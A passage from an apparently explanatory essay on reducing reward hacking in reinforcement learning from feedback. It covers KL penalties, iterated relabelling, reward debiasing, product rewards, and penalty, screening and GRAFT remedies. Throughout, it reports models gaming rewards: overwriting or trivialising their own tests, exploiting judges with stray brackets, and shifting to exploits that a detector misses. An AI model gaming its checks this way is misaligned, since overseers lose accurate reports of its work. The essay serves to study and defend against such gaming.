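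The argument for the method is that two very similar responses should get similar scores. If adding a few brackets moves the proxy reward from low to high, at least one of the two scores is probably wrong. A policy that depends on those brackets is on a narrow peak, so small changes to its parameters would lose the high reward. The formal proof assumes a continuous space of responses and a true reward that changes smoothly. These assumptions are awkward for text and more so for mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

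Ackermann and colleagues tested it on school mathematics problems. In some runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored the answers. In others, the reward came from fixed rules for correctness and format. These are the shares of test problems that the policies then solved:

| Reward and restraint | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% |
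| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rules, no restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Fixed rules, KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Fixed rules, gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The judge had the correct answer to every problem, yet policies trained without a KL penalty learned to exploit it with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The larger policy ended up far worse than it started. Adding the KL penalty helped enormously with this judge. With the more reliable rule-based reward, the same kind of penalty only hurt performance, and it lowered the smaller policy's score by about eight points.

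Gradient regularisation also did better than a KL penalty on general instructions. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, it won 59.2% of comparisons against reference answers, versus 52.8% for the KL penalty, 49.2% for resets and 44.2% for no restraint. GPT-4.1 Nano judged these comparisons and had also supplied the preference labels, so if it mistakes a flaw for quality, that error would affect both the labels and the win rates. All the policies were small by current standards, and larger ones might find different exploits.

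There is also a kind of fault that this method would probably miss. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favour a reward that is flat but wrong, although they did not see this happen. The preference for bulleted lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found in their ensembles may be an example. If a reward model overrates nearly every list, rewording the items doesn't change the error, so a policy that writes lists would be in a flat region.

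### When the reference model already has the fault

All distance-based penalties assume that the reference model is worth staying close to. Suppose 20% of its support replies already contained the false claim. At β = 0.2, 59% of the optimal policy's replies would contain it, compared with 0.6% when the claim was rare in the reference model. Even β = 1 would leave 26%, and no value of β could bring the share below 20% while the classifier overrates the claim.

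If the classifier recognises the fault, the penalty limits how far training corrects it. Suppose the classifier now scores the false reply 0.30 and other replies 0.60. At β = 0.1, the optimum reduces false replies from 20% to 1.2% of all replies, but at β = 0.5 it reduces them only to 12%. Increasing β to prevent new faults therefore also preserves more of the old ones.

This is a realistic problem. Pang and colleagues note that models trained only by imitation often give high probability to repetitive text and to translations that are much too short. Their German-to-English translator became more repetitive on long sources even with the largest KL coefficients they tried. A reference model already prone to repetition would help explain this, though they didn't test that.

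Pang and colleagues also discuss anchoring the policy to human writing instead of to another model. A second network learns to distinguish the policy's text from human-written examples, and training rewards the policy for making the two hard to tell apart. This would penalise repetition even if the reference model repeats itself. But training good text generators this way is difficult, and they expect the method to remove mainly the faults that are easy to spot.

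## Can the reward itself be repaired during training?

When the reference model already makes a mistake and the reward model scores it too highly, keeping the policy close to the reference model preserves the mistake. Developers then have to correct the reward. They can collect new judgements on what the policy now writes, remove a known bias, or change how the terms of the reward combine. They can also leave the score alone and change what the policy learns from responses that a detector flags as gaming.

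### Fresh labels on the policy's own text

Gaming makes a rare fault easier to find. In the customer-support example, if people compare 1,000 pairs of replies from the starting model, only about 2 pairs will contain both a false "problem solved" reply and an ordinary one. After 10 updates, about 62 pairs will, and after 20, about 500. A reward model retrained on those comparisons should learn to score the false reply low, as long as the people comparing the replies can tell that it is false.

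In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this cycle four times. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it using PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

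In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and ended below zero. Relabelling prevented this. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at large distances. This held whether the reward model learned from only the newest 1,000 comparisons, a mixed sample of 1,000 from all rounds, or all the comparisons pooled. Pooling gave the highest gold reward, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone.

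Newer data and more data both help. A reward model trained only on the newest comparisons has no more data than the first-round model had, so its advantage must come from training on text closer to what the policy writes. The mixed sample covers the same rounds as the pooled data but is a quarter of the size by round four, so most of the extra gain from pooling probably comes from quantity. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, twice what one round provides.

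Old comparisons are also worth keeping because new ones will hardly ever include the false support reply once a corrected reward model has made it rare again. A reward model trained only on the new comparisons could go back to overrating that reply.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, correcting the reward did not repair a policy that had already overoptimised. They got their best results by restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its outputs had become less varied, so training had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Ackermann and colleagues' reference resets also continued from the current policy but worked well, perhaps because those policies had not yet deteriorated when they were reset.

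Improvements were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every configuration. Average scores also hid part of the problem. In every round, the full distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL divergence.

The gold model gave consistent labels, which developers can't expect from people. New labels also can't correct an error that the labellers share. If people accept convincing wrong answers, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, each new round of labelling will train the reward model to accept them too.

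### Removing a bias with a name

Some biases are so familiar that developers can design the reward model around them. The usual example is length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) addressed it in *ODIN*, which gives the reward model two output layers on top of the same features $h$:

$$r(x,y)=\underbrace{w_Q\cdot h}_{\text{quality}}+\underbrace{w_L\cdot h}_{\text{length}}$$

The reward model gives each response a length score and a quality score, whose sum has to predict people's choices, as in an ordinary reward model. Extra training terms push the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and discourage that correlation in the quality score. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

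Suppose a 200-word answer has a quality score of 2.0, a 500-word answer has a quality score of 1.2, and the length score adds 0.5 for every 100 words. The totals are 3.0 and 3.7, so an ordinary reward model would score the longer answer higher, but removing the length score would put the shorter answer ahead.

A judge model may be as biased toward long answers as the reward model, so a single win rate can't show whether repairing the reward helped. The researchers varied the training settings and compared the judge's scores with response length. The correlation between reward and length almost disappeared, and the policies achieved a significantly better trade-off between judge score and length.

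The method can remove too much. If people prefer longer answers partly because they contain necessary detail, credit for that detail can go to the length score, and the policy loses some of its incentive to provide it. The method can also remove too little, because zero correlation rules out only a linear relationship. A reward that favours both very short and very long answers over average ones can have no correlation with length, yet a policy can still raise it by writing very long answers.

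*HARVE* offers a more general repair, which doesn't require retraining the reward model. The researchers collect pairs in which the reward model prefers an answer with a known fault to a good one, and average the differences between the two answers' features. This gives a direction $v$, scaled to length 1, that represents the fault. They then change the weights $w$ of the final layer:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha\,(w\cdot v)\,v$$

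For several faults, the edit removes the part of $w$ that lies in the space spanned by their directions. If moving one unit along $v$ raised the score by 0.8 before the edit, it has no effect at α = 1 and lowers the score by 0.2 at α = 1.25. The values of α, chosen on a separate set of examples, were between 1.10 and 2.50 for all eight models, so the edited models penalise the features associated with the fault.

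The edit targeted the three or four professional categories in which each model did worst, such as answers that cite false authority or drop necessary caveats. On new pairs from those categories, the models scored the good answer higher in 46% to 75% of cases before the edit and in 79% to 92% after it. In the other categories, accuracy changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 points.

Those small changes show that the repair is narrow, since removing one fault did not damage the rest of the reward model much or fix its untargeted faults. Correcting for length would not have been enough either, because the faulty answers in the professional categories were on average only 1% longer than the good ones. Both methods start from a fault that someone has already noticed and can measure or illustrate, so they would be little help with Pang and colleagues' translator, which favoured a different phrase in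 each run.

### A product instead of a sum

The food chatbot could make up for irrelevant replies with more food words because its reward added the two terms together. Multiplying them makes this harder. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, used a product to train a safety classifier, a model that decides whether a user's request is harmful. It writes out its reasoning, states the user's intent in one sentence and then gives a label. The reward is

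$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{label}}\times R_{\text{length}}\times R_{\text{intent}}$$

If the classifier's label is wrong, the reward is zero whatever the other terms are. For the intent term, a judge model compares the classifier's statement of intent with a human-written one. The length term discourages statements much longer or shorter than the human-written one.

Take a user who claims to be writing a novel and asks for an email that would trick office staff into revealing their passwords. The human annotator has written that the user wants a working phishing email, and has labelled the request harmful. If each term lies between 0 and 1, three invented sets of scores could look like this:

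| Output | Format | Label | Length | Intent | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, long and vague intent | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Wrong label, accurate intent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0 |
| First output, if the judge overrates its intent | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Averaging the scores gives the output with the wrong label the higher reward, because its good description compensates for the error, whereas multiplying them gives that output zero. More generally, a product of scores between 0 and 1 can never exceed the lowest one, so a high score can't make up for a very low one. Intermediate scores can still be traded against each other, since 0.9 × 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.9 are equal.

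But the product offers no protection when the judge is wrong. Overrating the vague intent by 0.6 raises the average by 0.15 and the product by 0.30. If the other three terms are all 1, the product equals the judge's score and includes its whole error, while the average includes a quarter of it. When this is true of every response in a group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the two rules equivalent, and the judge's score alone determines what training reinforces.

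Ferrao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,275 difficult requests, once with the full reward and once with only the format and label terms. Both models had to state the intent, but only the full reward depended on whether they stated it correctly. Across five outside tests, the full reward raised average F1 for detecting harmful requests from 0.818 to 0.836. The largest gains were on XSTest, which checks for overreactions to harmless requests (0.904 to 0.958), and on a collection of real conversations (0.685 to 0.743). Scores fell on two of the five tests.

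The confidence intervals for the two averages overlap slightly, and they measure uncertainty from the test prompts, not from training. Ten runs of another training method in the same paper, on differently sampled data, had a standard deviation of 0.010, over half the size of this gain. The experiment also introduced the length and intent terms at the same time and did not compare the product with a sum, so it is stronger evidence for rewarding accurate intent than for multiplication.

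The intent judge agreed with a domain expert on 74% of 100 sampled statements, while a second human agreed with the expert on 80%. That is respectable for such a difficult judgement, but the judge still makes many errors that a policy could exploit. The outside tests score only the final label, so they wouldn't detect a classifier that labelled requests correctly but had learned to phrase its statements to suit the judge.

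### Acting on flagged responses

A developer who can't correct the score in advance may still detect some gaming as it happens. The simplest response is to penalize every flagged output. Another is screening, which discards flagged outputs so that they don't directly affect the update. A third is inoculation prompting, in which the developer asks for the exploit during training and removes the request afterwards, so that the model associates the exploit with the request instead of learning it as a general habit. In an October 2025 example from Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, a model trained on demonstrations of cheating on tests did not learn to cheat if the training prompts had asked for cheating.

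Researchers compared all three remedies in 2025 by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let a program replace the function that tested it. Without any remedy, the trained model exploited the loophole on 79% of problems. With a perfect detector, a penalty reduced this to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Inoculation prompting was only partly effective, and its results varied widely between runs. The most protective prompt also harmed the model's programming the most.

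Penalties were also more reliable than screening when the detector made mistakes, and the rewards in this experiment help explain why. A program earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty was 3. An exploit therefore earned 0.5 if the detector caught it and 3.5 if it did not. If the detector misses 10% of exploits at random and the group's mean reward is $m$, an exploit's expected weight is

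$$\underbrace{0.1(3.5-m)+0.9(0.5-m)=0.8-m}_{\text{penalty}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{0.1(3.5-m)}_{\text{screening}}$$

A penalty makes training discourage the exploit as soon as the group's mean reward exceeds 0.8. Screening removes the exploits it catches, so only the missed ones count, and their weight is positive whenever the mean reward of the remaining responses is below 3.5. Screening therefore slows the learning of the exploit but never directly discourages it.

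The formula also shows how a penalty can fail. On a hard problem where nearly every honest program earns only 0.5, the mean reward may be below the exploit's average of 0.8. Training then reinforces the exploit, even though the detector catches nine out of ten attempts. One run with a 90% accurate detector failed this way. A penalty above 3.33 would have put the exploit's average reward below that of an honest failure. But the detector also flags some honest work, and a larger penalty takes more reward away from it. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with penalties did slightly worse at programming than those trained with screening.

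This calculation assumes that the detector misses exploits at random. If it always misses one kind of exploit, that kind earns the full 3.5, however large the penalty for the others. Policies can learn to exploit a detector whose output is part of their reward, just as they exploit any other proxy.

### Learning the exploit in removable parameters

GRAFT is a method that uses a detector without adding the detector's output to the reward. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's research blog in October 2026, summarises the method, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the full experiments.

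GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of parameters, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Both are active while the policy writes its responses. An unflagged response updates both adapters, while a flagged one updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter and releases the rest.

The method also leaves flagged responses out of the group mean. If three honest responses score 0, 0 and 1, and a flagged exploit scores 1, the mean is 0.33 instead of 0.50. The honest responses then have weights of −0.33, −0.33 and +0.67 before scaling, which add up to zero, so the exploit doesn't lower their weights. Some additional training uses only the retain adapter, on a task without loopholes, because people will eventually use the model in that configuration.

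Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT with Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returned both a solution and the function that tested it. It could cheat by making the test trivial, by removing one of the rules, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The detector caught every trivial test but missed the other two kinds of cheating.

With a penalty, the model stopped using trivial tests but removed a rule in about 26% of its responses. A developer who relied on the same detector would have seen no gaming. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. With GRAFT, the model used trivial tests in up to 38% of responses during training, but deleting the forget adapter brought all forms of cheating close to zero. The model's success rate on a version of the puzzle without loopholes was about 16 percentage points higher than before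 training, which matched the best alternatives. When the researchers updated both adapters on every response and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so directing the updates was necessary.

GRAFT probably worked here because the policy gained nothing by switching to another exploit, such as removing a rule. A trivial test already earned full reward, and the detector did not reduce it. When a penalty reduced that reward, removing a rule became the best exploit available.

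In a simpler experiment with ordinary text, a 135-million-parameter model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?", earning 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The detector missed only "indeed", and when detected gaming was penalized, the model learned to use that word consistently. Across this and five other small tasks, penalties and screening both led mostly to undetected forms of gaming, while GRAFT left the least gaming overall. However, the researchers trained GRAFT's retain adapter partly with a penalty for these tasks. Without any such separate training, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of the six.

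The detectors failed in different ways here and in the 2025 comparison, so these results do not contradict its finding that penalties did best. Some of the 2025 detectors made random errors, so no exploit could escape detection every time, whereas Ward and colleagues deliberately gave theirs a consistent blind spot. They chose tasks where penalties would fail and did not measure how often such failures happen in practice. The 2025 comparison also tested a judge model as the detector, which was only about 50% accurate during training but caught most exploits. Penalties based on it still gave protection, though the trained model learned less about programming.

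GRAFT can also fail. If the policy produces only exploits, the retain adapter has no honest responses to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is deleted, and performance on the intended task was often worse than with a penalty. Deleting the forget adapter removes undetected exploits only if they rely on what the adapter learned from detected ones. That seems plausible for different ways of rigging a test, but less so for prose, where a detector that catches invented sources may reveal little about flattery or padding. Ward and colleagues did not test judge models as detectors in reinforcement learning, although developers would most likely use a judge for prose.

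A developer who finds a faulty training task can also fix or discard it. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to do this after an assessment of cybersecurity incidents. It has also added tests for the behaviour involved, because its pre-release checks had not revealed how serious the problem was. Anthropic reports that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.
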